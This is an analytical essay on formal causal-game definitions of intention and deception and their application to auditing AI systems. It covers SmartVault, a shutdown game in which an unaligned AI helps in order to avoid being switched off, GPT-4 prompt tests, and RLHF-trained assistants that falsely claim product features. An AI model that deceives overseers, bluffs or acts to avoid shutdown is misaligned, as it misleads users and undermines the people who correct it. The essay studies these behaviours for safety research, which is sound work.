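### The agent's own picture of the world

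Louis wants to kill his uncle. While driving to his uncle's house, he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In a diagram of what really happened, a path runs from Louis's driving through his uncle's death to something Louis wants, so applying the definition to that diagram would wrongly classify the killing as intentional. But Louis believes that the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, and that hitting the pedestrian won't get him anything he wants. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the definition to the agent's subjective model, which correctly classifies the killing as unintentional. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same conclusion by arguing that Louis, given what he believed, would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, so the action itself was unintentional.

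Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in its subjective model. The term comes from Halpern's work on causation and is meant for cases where a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but Billy would have broken it with his own rock if she hadn't thrown. Her throw is still an actual cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw, the bottle would not have broken without her throw.

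The converse does not hold, and this produces a false negative. Suppose a car salesman lies about a car's mileage to win a commission, knowing that a colleague would tell the same lie if he didn't. The buyer ends up with the same false belief either way, so guaranteeing that belief changes nothing. Under the definition, the salesman therefore intends the commission but not the belief. Most people would say he intended both. The modeller can fix this by using a finer variable for whether the buyer believes *him*, since the commission depends on that.

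### Paths and means

Ward and colleagues also show that intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive, which requires a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility through the variable in question. Without such a path, the agent cannot intentionally cause the outcome, so the AI in SmartVault does not intend the human's guess. For any diagram with such a path, the agent does intend the outcome under some payoffs and probabilities. However, the incentive depends on what optimal policies could gain from control over a variable, while intention depends on why the agent chose the policy it follows.

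The shared test fits the idea that whoever intends an end also intends the means. A robot sent for coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, because it could skip any of these steps if that step were sure to happen anyway.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can count a means as intended but not the end it serves. In an example they credit to Sander Beckers, a student studies to get good grades, worth 10, which lead to a job, also worth 10. Studying lowers her payoff by 1, so it is worth 19 overall. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10. Under the definition, she therefore intends the grades but not the job. Adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades bring, and assigning the grades'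 value to it, fixes this. Not studying is then better only if the accomplishment and the job are both guaranteed, so she intends both. The 2024 definition has the same problem because it uses the same inequality in cases without chance.

The modeller's choice of variables and arrows can determine whether a false belief counts as intended. The hotel assistant that says one room is left can intend the customer's false belief as a means if the diagram runs from the phrase to the belief, then to haste, then to a booking. If the diagram instead runs directly from the phrase to haste, with the belief as a separate effect of the phrase, the belief is a side effect. Choosing between the diagrams requires evidence about how customers respond.

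### Foreseen but unwanted effects

Many lawyers would judge Bob more harshly over the car. Hal Ashton of University College London surveyed the criminal law for *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). *Direct* intent covers what a person acts to bring about. *Indirect* or *oblique* intent covers side effects that the person knows to be virtually certain, and in England and Wales it can be enough for murder. The American Model Penal Code has a rough equivalent in acting "knowingly", the second most serious of its four levels of culpability.

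The standard example is a plane's owner who blows it up in mid-air for the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to this case. The payout is worth 100, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value $k$. Bombing the plane is worth $100 + k$. Going shopping with the deaths guaranteed is worth $1 + k$, which is less whatever the value of $k$, so by this definition the owner does not intend the deaths. The 2024 definition gives the same answer, and Ward and colleagues state that it captures only direct intent.

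They list seven of Ashton's requirements for a definition and argue that theirs meets all but the one on side effects. To intend a result, an agent must foresee it, but the result need not be likely (an assassin who takes a shot that will probably miss still intends to kill). What counts as foreseeable depends on the agent's own model. An agent can intend a result without achieving it, and it also intends the means necessary to that result. To intend a future result, the agent must be committed to acting.

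To fix this, Ashton defines oblique intent separately. An agent that intends some outcome also obliquely intends any side effect whose probability exceeds a high threshold, given either the action or the intended outcome. Under the second condition, an owner whose bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off still obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, since they are certain to die if it does. This test is easier to apply because it doesn't require knowledge of the agent's utilities. It also implies that the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton concedes is slightly strange.

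Ashton's separate definition of *direct* intent is less successful at distinguishing aims from side effects. One clause allows us to infer an aim whenever the agent could have chosen an action that it foresaw was less likely to cause the result. Bob could have left the garage alone, so by this clause he directly intended to destroy the car. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting how courts infer aims from conduct, but it removes the distinction that the other definitions draw.

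The common-law tort of deceit requires the deceiver to intend that the victim act on a false statement, but Ashton cites the view that knowing the victim almost certainly will is enough. Applying this wider notion of oblique intent to SmartVault would bring back much of the breadth of the 2022 definition. If the AI knows that the human cannot read its coordinates, the human's continuing ignorance is a virtually certain side effect of an accurate prediction, so the AI would obliquely intend it. A physics teacher who knows that a simplified account of the atom will leave pupils with a false picture would also obliquely intend that picture.

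Direct intent seems the more useful concept for predicting what a system will do. An agent that acts in order to produce a false belief has a reason to try another way if the first fails, whereas an agent that merely foresees the belief does not. There is good reason for the law to use a broader concept when deciding who should pay for the damage.

### Compared with what?

The definition compares the agent's policy with a reference set that someone has to choose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show how much can depend on that choice. In their example, an agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, or do nothing. The agent values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George is worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so the agent saves George.

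Whether the agent intended to spare the shoes depends on which alternatives are in the set. If the only alternative is doing nothing, a guarantee that George lives makes doing nothing worth 10, and the agent intends only to save George. If the set includes saving Tom and Jim, a guarantee that the shoes survive makes that rescue worth 19, and the agent also intends to spare the shoes, which is surely part of the truth. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including in the set whatever society regards as the moral choice.

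Including every alternative can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a philanthropist values each school and each clinic at 1, and can fund five schools and four clinics, two schools and five clinics, or nothing. Either programme costs 1 to run, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6. If all the alternatives are included, guaranteeing five schools whatever the philanthropist chooses makes the second programme better, at 9. Guaranteeing four clinics would not change the choice, so the philanthropist appears to care only about schools. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the choice changes only when both the schools and the clinics are guaranteed. This gives the sensible answer that the philanthropist intends to support both.

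Exact ties are also a problem for the definition. Suppose a taxi driver picks one of two equally fast routes. If the chosen route is compared with the other one, the driver does not count as intending to arrive, because the other route is already just as good without a guarantee of arrival. To count the driver as intending to arrive, the definition has to compare the chosen route with staying put.

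For a system suspected of deception, the obvious alternative to include is an honest policy. In the shutdown game, comparison with truthfulness singled out the unaligned AI. If the alternative is never helping, always helping loses its advantage only if both types are guaranteed to stay on (10 against 10), and the definition then ascribes the intention to the aligned AI too. An auditor who reports whether a system intended something should therefore also report the alternatives considered.

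The 2024 definition also covers only one decision by one agent. Ward and colleagues point out that a whole policy can count as the decision, which lets the definition apply to a system that acts over many steps. But it has to treat a second player as part of the environment, as it did with the human in the shutdown game above. If the human could respond to a change in the AI's policy, the definition would also need to specify that response, and there may be several equilibria to choose from. Ward and colleagues leave the extension to several decisions for later work. This gap matters because deception involves at least a signaller and a target.

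### Reading intention from behaviour

It is hard to find out what causal model, if any, an AI system uses. Courts have a similar difficulty with people. In an English murder trial that Ashton quotes, the judge told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, and had to go by what he did and said. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never been a simple report on inner states, and that the law routinely infers or imputes it.

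Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version on the same lines: a system intends what it stops working for once the outcome is guaranteed. Let $\Gamma$ be a function that gives the system's policy for any version of its environment. In the environment $\mathcal{M}$, it follows $\pi = \Gamma(\mathcal{M})$. It behaviourally intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to a minimal set for which

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \;\neq\; \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi\mid\mathbf{W}}}),$$

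which means that guaranteeing the set changes what the system does. The test uses the real environment rather than the system's picture of it, and the observer doesn't need to know the system's goals.

The two versions agree when the system is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every intervention, and keeps to its policy only while that policy is strictly better than the alternative. If the system switches policies once the outcome is guaranteed, the new policy must be at least as good in that case, so the subjective inequality holds. Conversely, if the inequality holds, the old policy is no longer strictly better, so the system switches.

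The second condition is hard for deception to meet, because lying often carries no penalty. Suppose the hotel assistant is rewarded only for bookings. If a booking were guaranteed, the false phrase would be no worse than a true one, and the assistant might well keep using it out of habit. Under the subjective definition it intends the booking, since the inequality allows ties. The behavioural test would show no change and so no intention. When a behaviour carries no penalty, a positive result from the test is therefore more informative than a negative one.

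Ward and colleagues first applied the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. In earlier experiments by other researchers, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The trained agent ran to the end even when the experimenters placed a coin directly in front of it. Since the nearby coin did not change its behaviour, the agent did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was instead of heading for the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

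Ward and colleagues concede that checking every minimal set is infeasible, so the result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. Putting a coin in an agent's path also doesn't quite guarantee that the agent gets the coin whatever it does. Still, the test separates two agents that would have looked the same on the original levels, and it can do so even for a system that makes no predictions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) makes a related argument using the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, in which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This account doesn't explicitly require planning, although what a model-free agent has learned may not count as a "belief".

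The other demonstrations, from 2024, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Here the experimenter guarantees an outcome by writing it into the prompt. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

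They also instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana" once. When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, it just agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the question mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting, so it intended "banana" and not "apple". After being told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation towards monkeys first and moved on to the fruit once the user had said "monkey". These are single conversations, but they match the pattern that the definition requires for ends and for means.

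The last case is more doubtful. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make C-4, because it stopped helping once the user was guaranteed to know.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may have been like Louis, translating the text without registering what it was for until the user named the explosive. If so, it did not intend to teach anyone to make C-4, and the test gives the wrong answer. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the added sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In that case, it may have intended to instruct the user.

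The test still fails under the second reading, because if a system's goals change with the wording, the two prompts don't test the same goals. The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. A third prompt, which names C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it, would help separate these effects. If GPT-4 also refused that request, the refusal would be a reaction to the word, and the test would provide no evidence about why GPT-4 translated the text before the sentence was added.

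## Defining deception by intention and false belief

GPT-4 steered its user towards saying "banana" on purpose, but it deceived nobody. Deception also requires a falsehood that the target believes and the signaller does not. Ward and colleagues combined these elements in a three-page paper of May 2023. Under their definition, $S$ deceives $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if

1. $S$ intends to bring about $T$'s decision,
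2. $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false, and
3. $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

The tests below use this short form. A longer paper followed later that year.

Here, an agent believes $\phi$, in the sense of accepting it, if it acts as though it knew $\phi$ to be true and would have acted differently had it known $\phi$ to be false. To check this, the modeller adds an information link from $\phi$ to the agent's decision and compares what the agent does with and without the link. The second condition excludes propositions that don't affect the decision. For example, a commuter who takes the same train whoever wins an election has no belief, in this sense, about who will win.

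In the counterfactual sense used here, $S$ intends an effect on $T$ if $S$ would have chosen otherwise had that effect been certain anyway. Following Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the 2023 paper adds that an agent intends the best possible outcome of any variable it means to influence. The 2024 formula drops that rule, which changes the verdict in one case below.

### The war game

Ward and colleagues' main example is another variant of Cho and Kreps's signalling game. $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. $S$ knows its type, but $T$ does not. $S$ defends or retreats, and $T$ sees this and then attacks or holds off. $S$ earns 2 if $T$ holds off. It also earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. $T$ earns 1 for attacking a weak $S$ or holding off against a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

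In one equilibrium, $S$ always defends and $T$ attacks only if $S$ retreats. The honest alternative is for $S$ to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

| Expected payoff | $S$ always defends | $S$ is honest | $S$ is honest and $T$ is certain not to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong $S$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak $S$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $S$ on average | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| $T$ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

If $T$ were certain not to attack, honesty would earn $S$ 3.0, more than the 2.9 it gets by always defending. So $S$ always defends in order to prevent an attack. A strong $S$ would defend under either policy and $T$ would not attack, so guaranteeing no attack makes a difference only when $S$ is weak. By the 2024 formula, $S$ therefore intends the non-attack only in the weak setting.

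Let $\phi$ be the proposition that $S$ is strong. If $T$ could see $S$'s type, it would attack when $S$ was weak and not when $S$ was strong. In fact $T$ never attacks, so it acts as though it knew that $S$ was strong. $T$ therefore believes $\phi$, and this belief is false one time in ten. $S$ defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on $\phi$ and it does not believe $\phi$. All three conditions for deception hold when $S$ is weak. The deception lowers $T$'s average payoff by a tenth of a point.

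This verdict matches ordinary judgement about a bluff. It applies only when $S$ is not what it seems to be, whereas the 2022 verdict on the similar shutdown game is not limited in this way.

The war game has a second, odder equilibrium, in which $S$ always retreats and $T$ attacks only if $S$ defends. $T$ again never attacks, and so again believes falsely, one time in ten, that $S$ is strong. But a weak $S$ that retreats does what an honest one would do. A retreat is uninformative because a strong $S$ also retreats, though it would rather defend. Under the 2023 rule about best outcomes, $S$ intends the non-attack whatever its type, so the weak $S$ counts as a deceiver. Under the 2024 formula, $S$ intends the non-attack only when it is strong, and $T$'s belief is then true, so there is no deception, which seems the better answer.

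The three conditions do not mention equilibrium, so they also cover targets who are not playing a best response. The 2022 definition did not apply to the trusting human who leaves every helpful AI running although only 40 per cent of them are aligned. Under the three conditions, every unaligned AI that helps in order to stay on deceives this human, who acts as though each AI were aligned and would shut down any that they knew was not. The conditions also cover the used-car seller who vouches for the engine and the brakes at once. Under the 2022 definition, this seller had no incentive to deceive about either part. But the buyer would walk away from a car with a known engine fault, so under the three conditions the seller deceives the buyer about the engine when it is faulty.

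### False beliefs that nobody intended

In the minefield case, noise garbles submarine $S$'s honest report and leaves submarine $T$ with a false belief. Ward and colleagues say this is not deception, because $S$ intends to influence $T$'s decision but does not intend $T$'s false belief. That is the right verdict, but their definition does not require $S$ to intend any belief, only to intend $T$'s decision.

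The definition still gives the right result if "$T$'s decision" means the decision $T$ actually makes. Suppose the mines lie to the east, but $T$ hears "west" and steers east. $S$ wanted $T$ to steer clear. Guaranteeing that $T$ would steer into the mines would not make any other message more attractive to $S$, so $S$ did not intend this decision. If the condition meant only that $S$ intends to influence *whichever* decision $T$ makes, the honest submarine would count as a deceiver whenever the channel failed.

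Ward and colleagues give a hostile counterpart in the 2024 paper. A spy sends signals meant to lead submarines into minefields. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random and runs into the mines anyway. The spy does not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever he sent. So he has not deceived that crew, although he tried to.

The other innocent case is a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate. Once in a hundred calls, the umpire tells the player that a ball was in when it was out. The umpire intends the player to rely on the call, and the player does, so the umpire has intentionally caused a false belief. But the umpire acted as though the ball was in, and would have called it out had they known it was out. The umpire therefore believes the call, so the case fails only the condition that $S$ does not believe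 $\phi$. The definition follows Carson, who does not count mistakes as deception.

The definition works in the minefield case because the error frustrates $S$. It does worse when $T$'s error has nothing to do with $S$ but happens to suit it. Suppose a bookseller marks down a guide to Lisbon, and a customer buys it. She has misread her ticket and is flying to Porto. She would not have paid full price, and she would not have bought the guide at any price if she had known her destination. The bookseller intends the sale, since he would have kept the full price if she were certain to buy. The customer falsely believes that she is flying to Lisbon. The bookseller does not believe this, since he sets his prices without regard to her travel plans. All three conditions hold, so the definition counts this as deception even though he has deceived no one.

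Ward and colleagues comment that $T$ must be *caused* to have the false belief, but the written condition omits this requirement. Adding it doesn't clearly help. At full price, the customer would not have bought the book whether she knew she was flying to Lisbon or to Porto. If belief depends on what she does on that occasion, she would have had no belief about her destination at full price, so the discount "caused" her to have one.

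A better repair would require $S$ to intend the false belief itself, as the commentary on the submarines suggests. If the customer were guaranteed to believe she is going to Lisbon, the bookseller would still not charge full price, so he does not intend that belief. In the war game, if $T$ were guaranteed to believe $S$ is strong, honesty would be worth 3.0, so $S$ does intend that belief. The diagram has no variable for belief, so the modeller would have to add one.

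### SmartVault, and what its exclusion costs

In SmartVault, $S$ is rewarded only for accurate predictions, so it describes the vault in coordinates that the human cannot read. In 2022, Ward and colleagues found an incentive to deceive in this example. But under the 2023 definition, $S$ does not deceive the human, because its payoff does not depend on the human's guess and so it does not intend that guess.

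Only the intention condition excludes the case. Suppose the human learns nothing from the coordinates and always guesses that the diamond is there. The human acts as though it were there and would have guessed otherwise had they known that it wasn't. So the human "believes" it is there, and half the time this is false. $S$ gives coordinates whether or not the diamond is there, so $S$ does not believe that it is.

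This is the right result for assigning blame, but someone concerned with safety may care more about what happens to the overseer. In both games, $T$ earns 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The non-deceptive $S$ in SmartVault lowers $T$'s expected payoff from 1 to 0.5, a larger drop than the deceptive $S$ causes in the war game, from 1 to 0.9. Certifying that a system does not deceive would therefore offer little reassurance when the stakes are high.

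The practical risk arises when a designer uses the definition as a filter. Sahbane and colleagues' shielding method, which tests policies against these three conditions, would accept the SmartVault policy. The method fully checks for deception as defined, but it doesn't ensure that the overseer understands what the system reports. Partly for this reason, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, uses the term "deception" more broadly. It treats studies of non-strategic deception, such as hallucination, as valuable in themselves.

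The exclusion is also fragile. Suppose the developers add a bonus of 0.1 whenever the human reports that the diamond is safe. $S$ goes on giving coordinates, and the human goes on guessing "diamond", so $S$ now earns 1.1. Compare this with a plain, true statement:

| Guaranteed in advance | Worth of a plain, true statement to $S$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 |
| The point for accuracy | 1.05 |
| The guess "diamond" | 0.1 |
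| Both | 1.1 |

The true statement is as good as the coordinates only when both guarantees hold. By the 2024 formula, $S$ therefore intends the human's guess when the vault is empty, and deceives the human, although its behaviour is unchanged and the coordinates still account for ten-elevenths of its reward. Any bonus above zero has the same effect. An auditor who wants to exclude deception in such a system therefore has to know that its reward does not depend at all on the overseer's opinion, which is hard to ensure for a system trained on human approval.

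### A false belief held at ninety per cent

In the war game, $T$ knows the odds. After seeing $S$ defend, it correctly assigns a probability of 0.9 to $S$ being strong, and it holds off because that is the better bet. Yet in the one case in ten where $S$ is weak, $T$ counts as having a false belief. Most people would hesitate to say this, because $T$ thought only that $S$ was probably strong and allowed a one-in-ten chance that it was weak.

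Ward and colleagues reply that acceptance is the relevant notion for agents with incentives to influence each other's behaviour, and there are good reasons to agree. $T$ must either attack or hold off. Once it thinks $S$ is likely enough to be strong that it holds off, a weak $S$ is as safe as it would be if $T$ were certain. A poker player who folds against a bluff is rarely certain that the other hand is better, so a definition that required certainty would exclude most successful bluffs. Acceptance can also be assessed without access to $T$'s mind.

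But acceptance depends on $T$'s payoffs as well as its probability estimates. Suppose that attacking a weak $S$ were worth 20 to $T$ instead of 1. Faced with the same $S$ that always defends, $T$ would expect 2 from attacking and 0.9 from holding off, so it would attack. It would then count as believing that $S$ is *weak*, even though it would still estimate a 0.9 probability that $S$ is strong, and this belief would be false nine times in ten.

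Philosophers usually distinguish belief from acceptance for this reason. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that the two are distinct because practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. A treasurer can budget as though a contract will fall through without expecting it to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, Pascal Engel and others also argue that a belief is correct only if it is true, whereas other attitudes, including acceptance, do not have truth as their standard. On this view, $T$ made no mistake in the war game, where it placed a good bet and lost.

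Some philosophers infer belief from behaviour, but they generally use more behaviour than the 2023 definition does. In the encyclopedia's illustration of Daniel Dennett's view, we attribute to someone the belief that a hurricane may be coming because it makes sense of her boarding up the windows, making certain phone calls and stocking up on provisions. The 2023 definition uses a single decision, and $T$'s decision to hold off is compatible with any estimate above one half. Ward and colleagues concede that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour.

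The yes-or-no standard causes more serious trouble when $S$'s statement can express uncertainty but $T$'s decision can't. Suppose the organiser of an open-air concert posts an accurate forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain to encourage people to come. Posting costs nothing, and she earns the same from each visitor in any weather. The forecast persuades someone to come who would otherwise have stayed at home, and it rains.

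- The organiser intends the visit, because posting nothing would have been just as good if the visitor were certain to come.
- The visitor acted as though it would stay dry, and would have stayed at home had he known that it would rain.
- The organiser did not act as though she knew it would stay dry. Had she known that, she would have posted 0 per cent.

So under the definition, she deceived the visitor by telling him exactly what she knew. She would even have posted 100 per cent if she had known that rain was coming. Requiring her to intend his false belief would not help, because if he were guaranteed to believe it would stay dry, he would also be guaranteed to visit.

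One solution is to compare $S$'s policy only with an honest one, as Sahbane and colleagues do in the war game. The organiser is already following the honest policy, so there is nothing to compare it with and she counts as intending nothing by it. But this requires deciding which policies are honest before applying the definition, and making that decision is a large part of the definition's purpose.

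A graded measure of belief would avoid the difficulty more directly. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no belief may measure deception less precisely than a continuous one. In the war game, a weak $S$ that always defends counts as deceiving $T$ to the same extent whether 51 or 99 per cent of opponents are strong. A graded measure would separate these cases. It would also show that when $S$ is strong, $T$ is only 90 per cent sure of this but would have been certain if $S$ had been honest. The concert visitor's estimate, by contrast, is no further from the truth than the organiser's.

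*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a graded measure called belief misalignment, which correlates more strongly with human judgements of deception than four earlier metrics. Using a graded measure still requires someone to know the truth, which is simple in a two-type game. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes the difficulty of establishing falsity in practice as a key shortcoming of its own definition, which also depends on false belief.

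### Lying and indifference to the truth

The condition that $S$ does not believe $\phi$ is easy to meet, because any $S$ that acts the same way whether $\phi$ is true or false meets it, whatever $S$ knows. In the war game, a weak $S$ observes that it is weak, but because it always defends, it counts as believing neither that it is weak nor that it is strong. Sahbane and colleagues write that this $S$ "does not believe that X = weak". This follows from the definition, but it is a strange description of an agent that can see its own type. A commander who defended out of habit and had never counted his troops would also meet the condition.

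So the condition covers both a liar, who knows the truth and acts against it, and someone who doesn't care what the truth is. This helps if the purpose is to protect $T$, because an estate agent who tells every buyer that the street is quiet, without having been there, misleads buyers on noisy streets as effectively as one who has. But it makes the condition less suitable for assigning blame, since the law and ordinary morality often judge people more harshly if they knew the truth.

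Carson's definition also covers indifference, but it does not always agree with the behavioural version. By Carson's definition, Michael deceives Gertrude when he convinces her that the dangerous bridge is safe, although he has no opinion about whether it is. In the behavioural version, it depends on what Michael would have done had he known that the bridge was dangerous. If he would have said the same thing, he does not believe that the bridge is safe, so he deceives her. If he would have warned her, he counts as believing that it is safe, because he acted as though he knew it was and would have acted differently had he known otherwise. He therefore does not deceive her, and his assertion is an honest mistake, like the umpire's, even though he had no evidence for it.

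Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, see less difficulty here. They adopt the definition to decide which research counts as deception research, because researchers can test it by changing a system's inputs and observing what it does. They classify $S$ as persuading rather than deceiving if it operates as though the proposition were true. In their view, uncertainty and wilful ignorance complicate this distinction for people but not for algorithms, because the developer determines what an algorithm operates on. This is plausible for a hand-written poker program, but much less so for a system that has learned from human ratings what to claim and when, because no developer wrote down which propositions it treats as true.

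*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a small language model, Llama-3-8b, acting as a shopping assistant. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The researchers controlled whether the model knew that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, knew that it lacked the feature, or had no information. They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction.

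| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model took to be true, from the probabilities it gave to answers when they questioned it separately. Their measure of indifference is

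$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. An $r$ near 1 means sincerity, and an $r$ near −1 means systematic lying. Both give an index near 0, because the liar's claims also depend on the truth, only in reverse. An $r$ near 0 means indifference and gives an index near 1. The sign of $r$ thus separates the liar from the sincere speaker, and its size separates both from the indifferent one. The 2023 definition puts liars and indifferent speakers together, because it has no evidence about what $S$ holds true apart from the conduct under judgement.

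The trained assistant falls between these types. When it claims a feature it knows the product lacks, it does not believe the claim. When it has no information, only some of its claims count as beliefs. It claims the feature 84.5 per cent of the time without information and 67.9 per cent of the time when it knows the feature is missing, so it would not have made some of the uninformed claims if it had known. At least a sixth of the uninformed claims meet both requirements for belief, even allowing for the 2.2 per cent of cases in which it fails to claim a feature it knows is there. If the product lacks the feature, these believed claims count as honest mistakes under the definition, although the assistant had no more evidence for them than Michael had about the bridge.

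## Omissions and misleading truths

The shopping assistant misled customers by claiming a feature that the product lacked. An assistant can leave a customer with the same false belief by keeping quiet about the missing feature, or by saying only true things.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan classified such cases in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977). In deception by *commission*, $S$ helps cause the state of $T$'s beliefs, while in deception by *omission*, $S$ allows it to come about. Each can happen in four ways, illustrated here with the employee who knows that the board forced the chief executive out and a colleague who may believe a news story about ill health.

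| What happens to the colleague | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| She acquires a false belief | He tells her the chief executive was ill | He lets her read the false story |
| She keeps a false belief | He reassures her when she doubts the story | He says nothing when she repeats it |
| She loses a true belief | He talks her out of a correct suspicion | He lets someone else talk her out of it |
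| She stays without a true belief | He intercepts a memo that would have told her | He doesn't pass the memo on |

The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of research on human performance, notes that folk theories of deception attach more moral significance to acts of commission than to omissions.

Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 definition distinguishes the two columns. A causal game specifies $S$'s choices and their consequences, but it does not mark any choice as doing nothing. In the nuclear report game, the diagram and payoffs would be the same whether $S$ had to intercept the report to keep it from $T$ or only had to leave it unsent.

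The definitions also don't distinguish between acquiring a false belief and keeping one, because they apply to $T$ only at the time it decides. They give different results for the last row. Suppose the colleague doesn't know what to think, so she stays in her job but starts applying for others. She would stop applying if she knew that the chief executive had been ill, and resign at once if she knew about the mismanagement. She isn't acting as though either were true, so under the 2023 definition she has no false belief and an employee who hides the memo does not deceive her. Under the 2022 definition he can have an incentive to deceive her, because she would act differently if she had read it. Ordinary usage seems closer to the 2023 verdict, since she knows she is uncertain and people would say that he kept her in the dark rather than that he deceived her.

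Silence can also be informative. If a referee praises only a candidate's punctuality, an employer who knows how references work will infer that the referee had little else good to say. An omission misleads a target who knows $S$'s policy only if $S$ would also have stayed silent if the news had been good. The employee meets this condition, since he would have added nothing if the story had been true.

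### Silence compared with what?

Suppose the employee gains 5 if his colleague, who now believes the story, stays in her job. Telling her the truth would not in itself change his payoff, but it would make her leave. Silence is therefore worth 5 to him and telling her is worth 0. If she were certain to stay whatever he said, telling her would also be worth 5, so he intends her to stay. She acts as though the story were true, and he would have kept quiet whether or not it was true. All three conditions of the 2023 definition hold, so his silence counts as deception.

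But suppose the comparison is with *assuring* her that the story is true. That is also worth 5 without any guarantee, so her staying gives him no reason to prefer silence, and he does not count as intending her to stay. She got the belief from a newspaper, so his silence affects it only in comparison with telling her.

Definitions of harm face the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They warn against using the person's initial state as the baseline, because people change anyway, often for the better. They also describe attempts to estimate how a user would have changed without the recommender system. If the baseline for an omission is the person's absence, almost no omissions count as harm, since a silent employee usually leaves his colleague as well off as an absent one would have. The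 exception is when someone's presence creates an expectation. Swimmers take more risks when a lifeguard is watching, so a lifeguard who says nothing can leave them worse off than if there were no lifeguard.

The obvious alternative is *full disclosure*, under which $S$ says everything that would change $T$'s decision. Ward and colleagues say their 2022 definition covers lies of omission, and the information link it adds builds in this baseline. But people have legitimate secrets, such as the lowest price a seller would accept. Suppose a buyer values a house at 350 and the seller asks 320. Her lowest price is equally likely to be 300 or 320, and he can make only one offer. Paying 320 gains him 30. Offering 300 gains him 50 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 25 on average, so he pays 320.

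Suppose a buyer pays the seller's asking price of 320, but she would have taken 300. Telling him so would have cost her 20. If the price of 320 had been guaranteed, telling him would have cost her nothing, so she intends him to pay it. He acts as though she would take no less than 320, which is false. She does not believe it either, because she asks for 320 whatever her limit is. If the alternative is full disclosure, her ordinary bargaining counts as deceiving him. She also has a deception incentive under the 2022 definition.

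A narrower baseline is *what the target is entitled to expect*, which limits the comparison to policies that tell $T$ what it is entitled to know. This gives the right answer both for the seller's limit, which the buyer has no right to know, and for damp in the walls, which in many places he does have a right to know about. The seller's silence about her limit is already one of the permitted policies, so she counts as intending nothing by it. Her silence about the damp is not one of them, so it is compared with disclosure and counts as deception if the buyer would have walked away on being told.

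However, the diagram doesn't include entitlements. They come from law, custom and the relationship between the parties, and a company could try to reduce them with small print. The baseline also fails on plain bluffs. In the war game, $T$ has no right to know that $S$ is weak, so a weak $S$ that defends isn't withholding anything it owes $T$. Its policy would therefore not count as deceptive, although it is the clearest case of deception in the 2023 paper.

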